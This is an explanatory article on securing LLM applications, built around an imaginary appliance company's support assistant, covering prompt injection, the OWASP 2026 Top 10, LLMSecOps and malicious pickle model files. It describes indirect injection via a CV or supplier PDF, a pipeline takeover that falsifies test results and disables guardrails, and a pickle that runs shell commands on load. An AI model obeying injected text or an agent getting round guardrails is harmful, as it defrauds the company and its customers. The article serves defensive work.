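# Securing applications built on large language models, from the model file to monitoring in production

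## What an LLM application consists of and where it can be attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues a given text one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word. An LLM application is the software that sends text to such a model and uses its answer, together with the data, tools and permissions around the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also counts monitoring and human operators as parts of the system, because a sentence that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous when the same model has permission to write to a database.

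One example of an LLM application is a customer-support program, here called the support assistant, at a company that sells kitchen appliances. The company runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It downloaded the model from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people publish models. The support assistant retrieves passages from company documents and can issue refunds.

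### One request, from the customer's message to the log

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. Ordinary program code first combines this message with other text to form the prompt, which is what the model receives. The prompt starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as to be polite, to give refunds only within thirty days, and to pass anything above 100 euros to a colleague. The prompt also includes descriptions of the functions the model may request. The code then searches the company's documents for passages about damaged goods and copies the closest matches into the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search usually works by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

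The model may return a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the application to run a function. In the support assistant, the first call looks up the order and the next one issues the refund. Application code, not the model, runs each function, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, until the model produces a reply for the customer. The code then displays the reply and logs the exchange. An agent is an application in which the model chooses and makes a series of tool calls by itself, and the support assistant is a simple example.

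The customer's message is the easiest of these parts to attack, because whoever types it controls every word and can try again as often as the application allows. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes end users from outside attackers for this reason. End users hold valid credentials and work through the official interface, so perimeter defences do not stop them.

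Customers normally cannot edit the system prompt, although an employee with access to the deployment settings could. A more likely problem is that a customer gets the model to repeat it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) includes this exposure of hidden context in its 2026 list of LLM risks. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to assume outsiders could discover such text and to keep passwords and access tokens out of it.

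Anyone who can get text into the collection controls the retrieved documents. For an official returns policy, that may be two people in the legal department. But a support collection often also holds customer e-mails, old tickets and supplier PDFs, in which case almost anyone can get text into it. Retrieval can also give a customer a document they have no right to see. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that this can happen even when the underlying model is safe.

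People the company has never dealt with can attack the model itself: those who supplied its training data, its publisher, the operator of the hub, or somebody who swapped the file in transit. Tool calls are harder to attack, because an attacker can influence them only through text that the model processes. But the results of tool calls also enter the prompt, and an order record, for example, might contain a delivery note that the customer typed. Batzolis and colleagues also warn that a chain of individually permitted tool calls can produce an outcome that nobody authorised.

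The output matters when other software uses it. If the application pastes the reply into a web page or a database query without checking it, an attacker who can steer the model's wording can reach those systems too. The log holds names, order numbers and whole conversations, which an insider could read or alter. If the company later uses logged conversations as training data, text written by an attacker may shape a future model. Batzolis and colleagues identify this loop as a distinct security problem.

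### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Most of these routes put an attacker's text in the prompt. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer did not intend. The term dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the user types the text. For example, a customer tells the support assistant to forget its instructions and answer only in rhyme, and it does. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the text in material that the application feeds to the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate, who never touches the recruiter's system, has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

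Hashemi Natanzi and Tang separate prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules, for instance by producing text it would otherwise refuse to write. The two overlap, but an injected request for a refund breaks no safety rule, because the support assistant is meant to handle refunds.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. David C argues that no such fix exists for current language models, because the model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. It receives the system prompt, the customer's complaint and the returns policy as one sequence.

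Developers divide that sequence with special markers that label each passage as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and training teaches the model to give some labels more authority than others. But the labels are only one of many clues to a passage's source. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the labels affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise from that activity which marker was present. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect. They then applied it to conversations in which style and label disagreed, and the internal activity matched the style rather than the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion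 was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Their most detailed case study used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that a company might well choose for a support assistant.

The finding is consistent with earlier tests of nine models in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024). None of the models had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two, and putting instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's turn was not an adequate substitute.

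It is less clear whether the weakness is permanent. David C thinks that prompt injection may never go away in the sense that SQL injection did, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's architecture to rotate the numerical vectors that represent data tokens, so that the same word enters the model in a different form depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. Models tuned this way separated instructions from data substantially better and were more robust on injection benchmarks. This suggests that the missing boundary is due more to current designs than to something inherent in language models. But the improvement falls well short of the guarantee a parameterised query gives, and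 the change has to be made while the model learns to follow instructions, so a company that downloads a finished conventional model does not get it.

David C assumes that when a model can call tools, the worst case of an injection is whatever would happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. That is a sensible assumption for the support assistant, where someone who gets the right sentence into a supplier's PDF may in effect be able to issue refunds.

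### Calling a hosted model or running downloaded weights

The support assistant runs on the company's own servers. The company could instead have sent each prompt to a vendor-hosted model through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to send requests to another. The customer would notice no difference. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (2026), a study of Dutch institutions, distinguishes hosting arrangements by who operates the service, how they govern data and access, and who takes responsibility for the model over its life.

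A hosted model is quick to adopt, and the vendor looks after the model file and the servers. But prompts containing customers' names and complaints leave the company, and the company comes to depend on the vendor's prices and decisions. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) points out that a service with many users also has to keep context, often sensitive, for each of them on shared infrastructure. Batzolis and colleagues cite the risk that the temporary memory a server keeps to speed up generation can leak one customer's context into another customer's answer.

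An organisation can keep its prompts in-house by running the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, itself. According to *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models for analysing system logs, the organisation can then restrict access and decide what to record under its own rules, but it has to secure the model server, the document search and every stored prompt and answer itself.

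*OllamaDrama* (2026), a study that used decoy servers to observe attacks, describes the interface of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Besides answering prompts, the interface can list the installed models, show their prompt templates, transfer weights to and from remote sites, and delete model files. Anyone who can reach an Ollama server can do all of this unless something in front of it checks users' identities. University Hospital Bonn runs open-weight models on its own premises as a permanent service for more than 10,000 employees. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), which documents the system, notes that such deployments still rely on outside software components, packaged software images and the code that loads the model, any of which can put data at risk.

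If a model's weights are open, an attacker can download the same model and refine an attack in private before trying it on the company. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) adds that patching a language model robustly is expensive, so fixes may come slowly, although users can retrain the model and add safeguards. The attacker keeps this advantage even if the company rents the open-weight model from a vendor, because the weights are still public.

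Prompt injection works much the same whether a company runs a model itself or uses one through an API, because either way the model receives instructions and documents in one sequence. The biggest difference is the model file. A company that downloads weights has to load a third party's file onto its own machine, which an API customer never does, and some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code as they load.

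### From DevOps to LLMSecOps

Most of the vocabulary for deploying and updating the support assistant comes from ordinary software. DevOps, which had its first conference in Ghent in 2009, combines software development and day-to-day operation into one largely automated process with shared responsibility. This process depends on the release pipeline, also called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), a series of automated steps that build, test and deploy each change. *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026) defines DevSecOps as the integration of security directly into DevOps workflows. In practice, teams run security checks inside the pipeline from early on, rather than leaving them to a separate team at the end.

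Machine learning then got its own version, MLOps, because a trained model's behaviour depends on data as well as code. LLMOps adapts MLOps to applications built on large language models. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) lists what LLMOps adds, including prompts, document retrieval, guardrails (filters that check a model's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them) and token costs. Few teams building these applications train a model from scratch. Alenezi (2026) observes in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* that what changes between versions is often a prompt or a document collection.

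Alenezi describes the system's configuration as c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e), where k is the code, d the data, f the definitions by which the system transforms data, θ the model's weights, p the prompts and the logic that connects them, and e the computing environment. The system's behaviour is a function B(c) of the whole configuration. If a colleague rewrites one paragraph of the returns policy, the support assistant may start granting different refunds even though no programmer has changed the code. To reproduce the assistant's behaviour on a given day, the company needs all six items as they were that day.

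LLMSecOps, modelled on DevSecOps, builds security work into every stage of developing and running an LLM application. OWASP's *Solutions Reference Guide Q2_Q3’25* (2025) uses this term, while OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape For LLM and Gen AI Apps Q2 2026* (2026) prefers "LLM and Gen AI SecOps" for much the same thing. *SecMLOps* (2026), which covers machine learning in general, says language models need extra attention because prompts give attackers a new way in and because organisations deploy pre-trained models whose training data and procedures they cannot inspect.

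The release pipeline is also a target. Batzolis and colleagues describe an attacker who takes it over, inserts a tampered model, falsifies the test records so that the model appears to have passed, switches off the guardrails and silences the alerts. They derived this scenario by analysis and do not report it as an observed attack, but it is still a good reason to guard the pipeline at least as carefully as the application it releases.

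### Where a defence can act

A company can defend an LLM application before the model is loaded, before the application is released, or while it runs. Before loading, the company can examine the model file and whatever comes with it, and check who made the model. Before release, it can attack the assembled application in a test environment and hold back a version that fails. At runtime, it can filter text, limit what tool calls may do, and watch for odd behaviour. A company that uses a hosted model leaves most of the checks before loading to its vendor.

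These are points in time, and the same kind of control is often needed at several of them. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the American research institute RAND, divides the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment and operation. Eleven of its fifteen families of controls appear in all four stages. Runtime monitoring appears only in deployment and operation.

Securing one part of an application rarely makes up for neglecting another. Batzolis and colleagues argue that controls on the running application can seldom repair a compromise already present in the weights. Checking the model file and thoroughly testing the support assistant before release are likewise not enough to stop indirect prompt injection, because the malicious instructions can arrive later, for example in a supplier's PDF.

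## Ranking the risks and finding the tools that address them

A company that cannot secure everything at once usually starts with the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance. OWASP dates the current edition 3 August 2026. The list has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide to the list by the software vendor Respan.

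### The ten risks of 2026

| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Risk | What goes wrong | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text that the model reads changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | A customer's message, or a line hidden in a supplier's PDF |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches someone with no right to it | One customer's address turns up in another customer's chat |
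| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The application lets the model do more than its job requires | The refund function pays any amount on any order |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software package differs from what its supplier promised | The weights from the model hub |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone plants harmful material in data that the model learns from or retrieves | Old tickets and customer e-mails in the document collection |
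| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use up computing capacity or money without limit | Very long messages that keep the model server busy |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | People or programs act on a plausible but wrong answer | The assistant miscounts the days since delivery and grants a late refund |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | An outsider extracts instructions or other text that users should not see | The refund rules and the descriptions of the assistant's functions |
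| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Similarity search returns passages it should not, or someone reconstructs a text from its embedding | The search returns a confidential supplier contract |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | A reply containing program code runs in a colleague's browser |

Only the first two risks kept their places. Improper output handling fell furthest, even though OWASP widened the entry to cover, for instance, insecure code written by programming assistants. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the fall was "a relative move on a crowded list". OWASP also put newer attacks under existing headings instead of adding categories. Instructions hidden in images or audio now count as prompt injection, and poisoning now includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model)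 that removes safety behaviour.

The new order also changed the numbering. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026, so a test report that cites a number without a year is ambiguous. The two are easy to mix up, as Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found that OWASP's landing page still presented the 2025 list as the latest on 12 August.

OWASP limits this list to models used as a component of an application. Since December 2025 it has had a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers models that act through tools, keep memory between sessions and whose actions have consequences elsewhere. The support assistant falls between the two, since it mostly answers questions but can also pay out money. Respan reports that OWASP advises reading both lists in such cases.

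### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to categorize the records. Of these records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for the classifiers to assign a category.

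The vote counts for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. The project leads chose this split deliberately, and they call the list "a consensus product" that one noisy year of data should not overturn (quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, 2026). The incidents can still move a risk up or down when they disagree sharply with the vote.

Averaging positions with these weights does not reproduce the published order. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but by incidents alone it would fall outside the top ten, so its average position would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure ranked about equally high on both measures. If it came second on each, its average would be 2, and it would lead the list. OWASP therefore presumably combined scores rather than positions, so that a wide lead in the vote could offset a low incident score.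 The published ranks do not show the size of these gaps, so a company can't infer much from the difference between, say, fourth and fifth place.

Excessive agency rose three places because votes and incidents agreed on it. They differed most on misinformation, which practitioners put near the bottom and the incident count put near the top, so it ended up seventh. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, another vendor's commentary, suggests that security staff mostly think about attackers, whereas many recorded failures involved no attacker, only a wrong model output that something downstream relied on. That seems plausible. Mend.io also calls these the most expensive failures, which is harder to support from a count of incidents, because frequent failures can still be cheap.

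### Why prompt injection hardly appears in the incidents

OWASP attributes the low count to what it calls a defence effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes it as saying that teams "fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the count would rise if companies stopped spending money on prevention.

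The way incidents reach a database could produce the same result. A vulnerability database mostly holds reported flaws in named products. Suppose a line hidden in a supplier's PDF gets the support assistant to issue three refunds. There may be no flaw in a named product to report, and the company has little reason to publicise its loss. It may not even notice, because the refunds look like any others in the log. By contrast, when a chatbot invents a returns policy, the customer who receives the answer can post a screenshot. Uneven reporting would help to explain both surprises in the data, the scarcity of prompt injection and the abundance of misinformation. Even a collection devoted to AI incidents has gaps of this kind. OWASP invites readers to submit cases for its *GenAI Exploit Round-up Report Q1 2026* and warns that it is "not designed to be an exhaustive report".

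Labelling may matter as well. The 2026 edition contains a diagram, which DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes, that arranges the ten risks in three rings:

- The outer ring holds the entry points for an attack: prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning.
- The middle ring holds the weaknesses that amplify it: hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses, improper output handling and excessive agency.
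- The centre holds the final impacts: disclosure of sensitive information, unbounded consumption and misinformation.

One attack can pass through all three rings. If an injected instruction makes the support assistant reveal a customer's address, the public report may describe the leak at length and barely mention the injection. A classifier that assigns one label to each incident might then label this one as disclosure and leave it out of the count for prompt injection.

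Public counts cannot settle the matter, because neither failed attacks nor unreported ones appear in the database. Telling them apart would require companies' internal figures on how many injections people attempted against a set of monitored applications, how many succeeded, and how many of the successes became public.

The limited indirect evidence suggests that poor reporting explains much of the gap. Ye and colleagues' attacks on an agent often succeeded when the model confused the sources of its text. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. It therefore seems unlikely that defences alone explain why so little is on record, unless most of the protection lies outside the model. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) accepts that defences have had an effect, but describes injection through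 images, audio and video as mostly undefended.

A third possibility, which would weaken the case for OWASP's ranking, is that damaging injections really have been rare so far, perhaps because attackers have easier ways to steal. A vote among worried practitioners cannot rule this out. Even then, the kettle company would still have little reason to relax, because its model is vulnerable to injection and can issue refunds, and any customer can try to exploit it.

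### Threat lists from MITRE and NIST

OWASP's list is a good inventory of weak points, but it is less helpful for following an attack from beginning to end or for deciding who in a company should deal with it. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, helps with following attacks. It sorts techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, and illustrates them with case studies. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), helps a company organise its response by dividing the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. A companion document of 2024, NIST AI 600-1, applies the framework to generative AI and includes risks that do not require an attacker, such as harmful bias. Neither MITRE nor NIST ranks its entries as OWASP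 does. The kettle company might use ATLAS to trace the route from a supplier's PDF to a fraudulent refund, and NIST's framework to decide who may approve a new refund function. It can also use these resources alongside OWASP's list. Invicti reports that an appendix to the 2026 Top 10 maps all ten risks to nine frameworks, including ATLAS and both NIST documents.

### A short ranking for the support assistant

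A particular company can't decide what to do first from these lists alone. Eric draws one useful rule from OWASP's diagram: attacks move from the outer ring to the centre, but defence should start at the centre, with the harm the company can least tolerate. For the support assistant, that might well be money lost through refunds. That loss fits none of the three impacts OWASP puts at the centre, so the company has to add it.

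The next table ranks six ways the assistant could fail. Likelihood, damage and the cost of the control each run from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Priority is likelihood times damage, divided by cost. The scores are guesses about an imaginary company, and a real company would use its own.

| What could happen | Likelihood | Damage | Cost of control | Priority | First control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays a refund that the customer is not entitled to | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Enforce limits on amount and date in code |
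| One customer sees another's order | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Look up orders only under the customer's own login |
| Loading the model file runs an attacker's code | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Choose a file format that cannot carry code |
| Very long requests tie up the server | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Limit the length and number of requests |
| The assistant misstates the returns policy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Show the relevant passage beside the answer |
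| The weights contain a backdoor, a harmful response to a secret trigger | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Prefer a publisher with a verifiable record |

Prompt injection has no row of its own because it is one cause of the first two failures. The model could also cause either failure by mistake, without an attack, and the same controls would help.

Refunds come first mainly because the control is so easy to add. The 100-euro limit is now only a sentence in the system prompt, which a prompt injection can override. The company could move the limit into the code that runs each refund and allow at most twenty automatic refunds a day. Automatic refunds could then cost the company no more than 2,000 euros a day, whatever anyone persuaded the model to request.

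The lower rankings depend heavily on the guesses. If the company had to honour whatever the assistant promised, a misstated policy would score 2 for damage instead of 1, and its priority would rise to 3, level with the second and third rows. Long requests score low on damage because the company runs its own server, so an attacker can slow the service but cannot run up a vendor's bill. They should score higher with a hosted model that charges by the token. The check on the model file has only a middling priority, but the company has to do it first because it is of little use once the file is loaded.

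Wilson recommends read-only tools, requests that run under the user's own identity, a checkpoint between the model and whatever it controls, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. Constantin (2026) summarises this advice in *The hardest AI security problems*.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with part of this. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own faults, so restricting it for safety may leave it less secure. This may be true of a system that maintains its own code, but the support assistant repairs nothing and gains little from being able to pay out 5,000 euros. His stronger objection is that an agent's behaviour is new each time it runs, so nobody can review all of it in advance, and a company that relies only on approval steps will miss failures it could have detected by watching the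 system.

### OWASP's Solutions Landscape

Some of the controls in the table take only a few lines of code. For others, a company may prefer to buy a product or adopt an open-source one. OWASP's *LLM and Generative AI Security Solutions Landscape* (2024), published on 24 October 2024, was the first edition of a guide to such products. OWASP's *AI Security Solution Landscape*, a page that collects the later versions, lists one edition for the first quarter of 2025, one for the second and third quarters of 2025, and one for the second quarter of 2026. OWASP dates the latest 17 March 2026 and describes it as "Updated Quarterly", although only four editions appeared in those seventeen months. There are also separate editions for agents and, according to OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Initiative*, for red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.

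Each edition matches products to stages of development and operation and to the risks in the Top 10. The latest edition appeared in March, five months before the new Top 10, so it cannot reflect the new ranking.

On 2 September 2026 OWASP (2026) announced an expanded online directory, the *AI Security Landscape*, to go with these documents. It has 145 entries for generative AI, 84 for agents and 39 for red teaming, or 268 in total. By type, it lists 238 commercial products and 40 open-source ones, so about six in seven are commercial. The counts by type add up to 278, probably because OWASP counts some products under both types. The filters still use the Top 10 numbering of 2025 and 2023, so a buyer who looks up LLM06 using the 2026 list would get tools for the wrong risk.

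Four kinds of product recur in the Landscape, and the directory has examples that give a fair idea of each:

- An LLM firewall stands between the users and the model and inspects the traffic. Radware says that its product blocks prompt injection and attempts to extract data before a prompt reaches the model.
- Guardrails often run inside the application itself. Fiddler AI advertises some that respond in under 100 milliseconds.
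- Automated benchmarking runs a large set of test prompts against a model or an application and scores the results. HiveTrace Red, an open-source red-teaming tool in the directory, does something close to this by generating its attacks automatically.
- Security posture management keeps track of a company's AI components, their settings and who has access to them. Veza's product shows which people, machines and agents can reach models and training data.

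The category names overlap a good deal. NeuralTrust calls its product a firewall, but it inspects replies and tool calls as well as prompts, so it is effectively a set of guardrails. Another product, ai&me, combines testing, a firewall and evaluation after deployment. A buyer learns more from where a product sits in the application and what it can block than from its category.

The directory also tags products by stage of work. Testing and evaluation has 110 entries and monitoring has 93, while preparing training data has 27 and release has 23. Vendors submit their own products, so the counts reflect what companies are selling rather than how much protection each stage needs. A team worried about what it downloads and releases may find fewer products to choose from.

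### How a product gets listed, and who pays for the project

Someone must fill in a form to get a product listed. OWASP says it reviews submissions "for accuracy" and will reject any description that mentions competitors or compares the product with theirs. The published requirements do not include testing the product.

The review appears to be fairly light. Fiddler AI claims "the industry's fastest guardrails" in its entry, and Alice claims the world's largest dataset of its kind. Both sound like the competitive positioning that the rules forbid. The Varonis entry lists its product as "AI Security Solution Landscape", but the description calls it Atlas. Somebody apparently entered the guide's name in the wrong field.

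A listing therefore shows that a product exists, that somebody claims it addresses certain risks, and that OWASP accepted the description. It doesn't indicate how many attacks the product stops or how many harmless messages it blocks by mistake. OWASP doesn't claim that it does, and says in the directory that this is "not a comprehensive list or an endorsement". Because the list is not comprehensive, a product's absence is not evidence against it. OWASP calls the March edition "peer-reviewed", but reviewers can check that a document is sensible without running the tools it lists.

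Several of the project's sponsors sell security products. The September announcement named F5 and WitnessAI as new gold sponsors and Evoke Security and Mondoo as new silver sponsors. The security vendors TrojAI, Prompt Security and Lasso also appear on OWASP's sponsor pages. Wilson is also chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin advises readers to keep both roles in mind.

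All these companies benefit when customers worry about the risks on the list, which is a reason for some caution about its tone. There is no sign that a sponsor bought a place in the ranking or in the directory. Much of the advice concerns permissions, spending limits and human approval, which also suggests it is not a sales pitch. Mend.io, which sells AI security tools, concedes that application security teams have had such controls for twenty years.

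The kettle company could put its refund limit into code this week without buying anything. If it later considers a firewall or guardrails, it would learn more by testing them on a few hundred of its own past conversations, plus some known attacks, than by reading any entry in the directory.

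## How loading a model file can run an attacker's code

The kettle company has to load the model it downloaded before it can test a guardrail or anything else on the support assistant. With some file formats, loading alone can give whoever made the file control of the machine.

### What a saved model contains

A trained model in a computer's memory consists mostly of weights, stored in large arrays of numbers. To use them, the program also needs the model's structure, such as the number and types of its layers. Writing the weights and structure to a file is called serialisation, and rebuilding them from the file is called deserialisation.

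A model's numbers are easy to store safely, but its structure is harder because researchers keep inventing new kinds of layer and defining them as their own Python classes, which no fixed file format can anticipate. Python's built-in serialisation format, pickle, can store almost any object. *Never a dill moment* (2021), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the reasons pickle became popular in machine learning: it needs no extra software, it handles custom objects, and it lets people interrupt training, resume it later and share the result. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks, also adopted pickle. A traditional PyTorch model file is essentially a compressed archive containing a pickle, even if it stores only weights.

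This is a risk when people load files from strangers, as they often do, but not when a researcher reloads her own work. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle model. Many of these also offered the same model in a safer format. Six months later, Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still described pickle as a pervasive security problem.

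### The pickle machine

A pickle file is a small program that Python runs with a built-in interpreter called the pickle machine. According to comments in Python's source code, the machine carries out each instruction in the file once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic.

The machine keeps objects on a stack, and most instructions add something to the top or take something off it. It also has a memo, a numbered store for objects to be reused, such as an array shared by two parts of a model. When the machine reaches STOP, it returns the object on top of the stack as the result of loading the file.

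Most instructions only build data. To rebuild the list [1, 2], for instance, the machine pushes an empty list, a marker and the two numbers, and then moves everything above the marker into the list. But instructions like these can't rebuild an object of a class that somebody invented last week. For that, the machine has to find the class or function in the Python software on the computer and use it:

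- GLOBAL contains the name of a module (a file of Python code) and the name of a function or class in it. The machine imports the module and pushes the function or class onto the stack.
- STACK_GLOBAL, a later addition, does the same but takes the two names from the stack.
- REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and pushes whatever it returns.

The function that REDUCE calls is ordinary Python running outside the pickle machine, so the machine's lack of loops and arithmetic does not restrict it.

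The Python documentation's *pickle* page explains that pickle stores functions only by name, without their code, so a file can call only functions that the victim's computer already has. This restriction doesn't stop an attacker, because every Python installation includes functions that run operating-system commands, as well as `exec`, which runs any text as Python code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* points out that an attacker can therefore store a program in the file as plain text and pass it to `exec`.

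Importing a module can itself run code, because Python runs the module's top-level statements the first time it imports it. A programmer asked whether it was risky to load a pickle that strangers could edit. In May 2000, Python developer Fredrik Lundh answered "yes" and gave an example that ran a script already on the victim's disk (Lundh 2000, *Is unpickling data a security risk?*).

GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL and REDUCE are among several instructions of this kind. BUILD, for example, finishes an object by calling a method on it if the object has a suitable one. A copy of the Python 3.15 source code at remotebranch.eu groups eleven instructions in one category for importing, calling and building objects.

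### How `__reduce__` writes a call into the file

Pickle normally writes these instructions when a program saves an object. It can call the object's `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and its arguments. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments to the file, followed by REDUCE. When a program loads the file, the pickle machine calls the function with those arguments to rebuild the object.

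Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified machine-learning library. Its class for arrays of weights has a `__reduce__` method that returns a function for reading weights from disk, together with a file name. The pickle contains only the function's name and the file name, and the machine that loads it calls the function to get the weights. Pickle doesn't require the function to have anything to do with weights, so an attacker can define a class whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that runs system commands. The attacker can also skip the class and write the pickle's instructions directly.

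Harmless files also contain such calls. A sample listing in the Python source shows that in the oldest version of the format, saving the three bytes "abc" produces an import and a call to a standard function for encoding text. Whether a file is suspicious therefore depends on which function it calls and with what arguments, not on whether it contains REDUCE.

### A file that prints two words

The Python documentation has a handwritten pickle that does nothing except print "hello world". It consists of six instructions, each of which begins with a single character. The short descriptions in *Security of Python’s pickle and marshal modules* make it possible to follow the file step by step:

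| Character | Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|---|
| `c` | GLOBAL | Reads the names `os` and `system` and imports that function, which runs operating-system commands | the function |
| `(` | MARK | Pushes a marker | the function, the marker |
| `S` | STRING | Pushes the text `echo hello world` | the function, the marker, the text |
| `t` | TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into a list of arguments and removes the marker | the function, the arguments |
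| `R` | REDUCE | Calls the function with the arguments | 0 |
| `.` | STOP | Returns the top object and ends | empty |

Loading this file displays `hello world` and then `0`. The words appear during the fifth step, when the operating system runs the `echo` command. The `0` is the function's return value, which means the command succeeded. Python treats this value as the object stored in the file.

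Someone who expected a language model and got a zero would notice. Hugging Face's example avoids this by first printing a line through `exec` and then continuing with the instructions of an ordinary pickle, so the user also gets the data they wanted. The result of the `exec` call stays lower in the stack, and STOP returns only the top object. In the same way, a real model with a few added instructions can load and work normally.

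### Why Python's developers do not treat this as a bug

When Python runs code while loading a pickle file, it follows the format's specification, so this is not a bug. The documentation warns that a malicious pickle can run arbitrary code and that readers should load only pickles they trust.

Python once tried to restrict these calls. Up to version 2.2, REDUCE could call an ordinary function only if somebody had marked it as safe. The developers removed the checks in version 2.3. According to comments in the source, nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee that loading untrusted pickles was safe, and no use of the format justified the effort. In a message to the developers' mailing list, quoted in van Rossum (2003), *new features for 2.3?*, Python's creator Guido van Rossum dismissed the checks as "pseudo security features" and called loading untrusted pickles "insane".

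Pickle would have been difficult to fix later anyway, because Python's developers promise that old pickles will stay readable and so never remove an instruction or change its meaning. Removing GLOBAL and REDUCE would stop many legitimate files from loading. A program can instead use a restricted loader, which allows only functions and classes on an approved list. Recent versions of PyTorch do this by default, but Kellas and colleagues found a library that turns this protection off so that its own models will load.

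### When the code runs and what it can reach

The attacker's code runs while Python is rebuilding the model from the file, before the model can produce any text. Testing the model's answers or inspecting them with a guardrail therefore can't prevent the attack. By the time an engineer has loaded five candidate models to compare their replies, any attacker's code in the five files has already run.

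The attacker's code runs with the permissions of the program that loads the file. On the engineer's laptop, it can usually open everything the engineer can, including saved passwords and access keys. If the program runs under an administrator account, the attacker gets administrator rights.

Kellas and colleagues report that researchers have found malicious pickle models on Hugging Face that collected information about the system, stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control. One study they cite found that the rate of malicious uploads had risen fivefold in a year. Trail of Bits built a demonstration in 2021 that listed the files in the current folder and sent them to a remote server. The firm was also concerned that a malicious file might reach other customers' models on a cloud service that did not separate them properly.

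On the support assistant's server, the damage would depend on how the company had divided the work among programs. If a single program loads the model, searches the documents, looks up orders and issues refunds, the attacker could read customers' messages as they arrive and copy the document collection. They could also take the credentials the program uses for the order database and the payment service.

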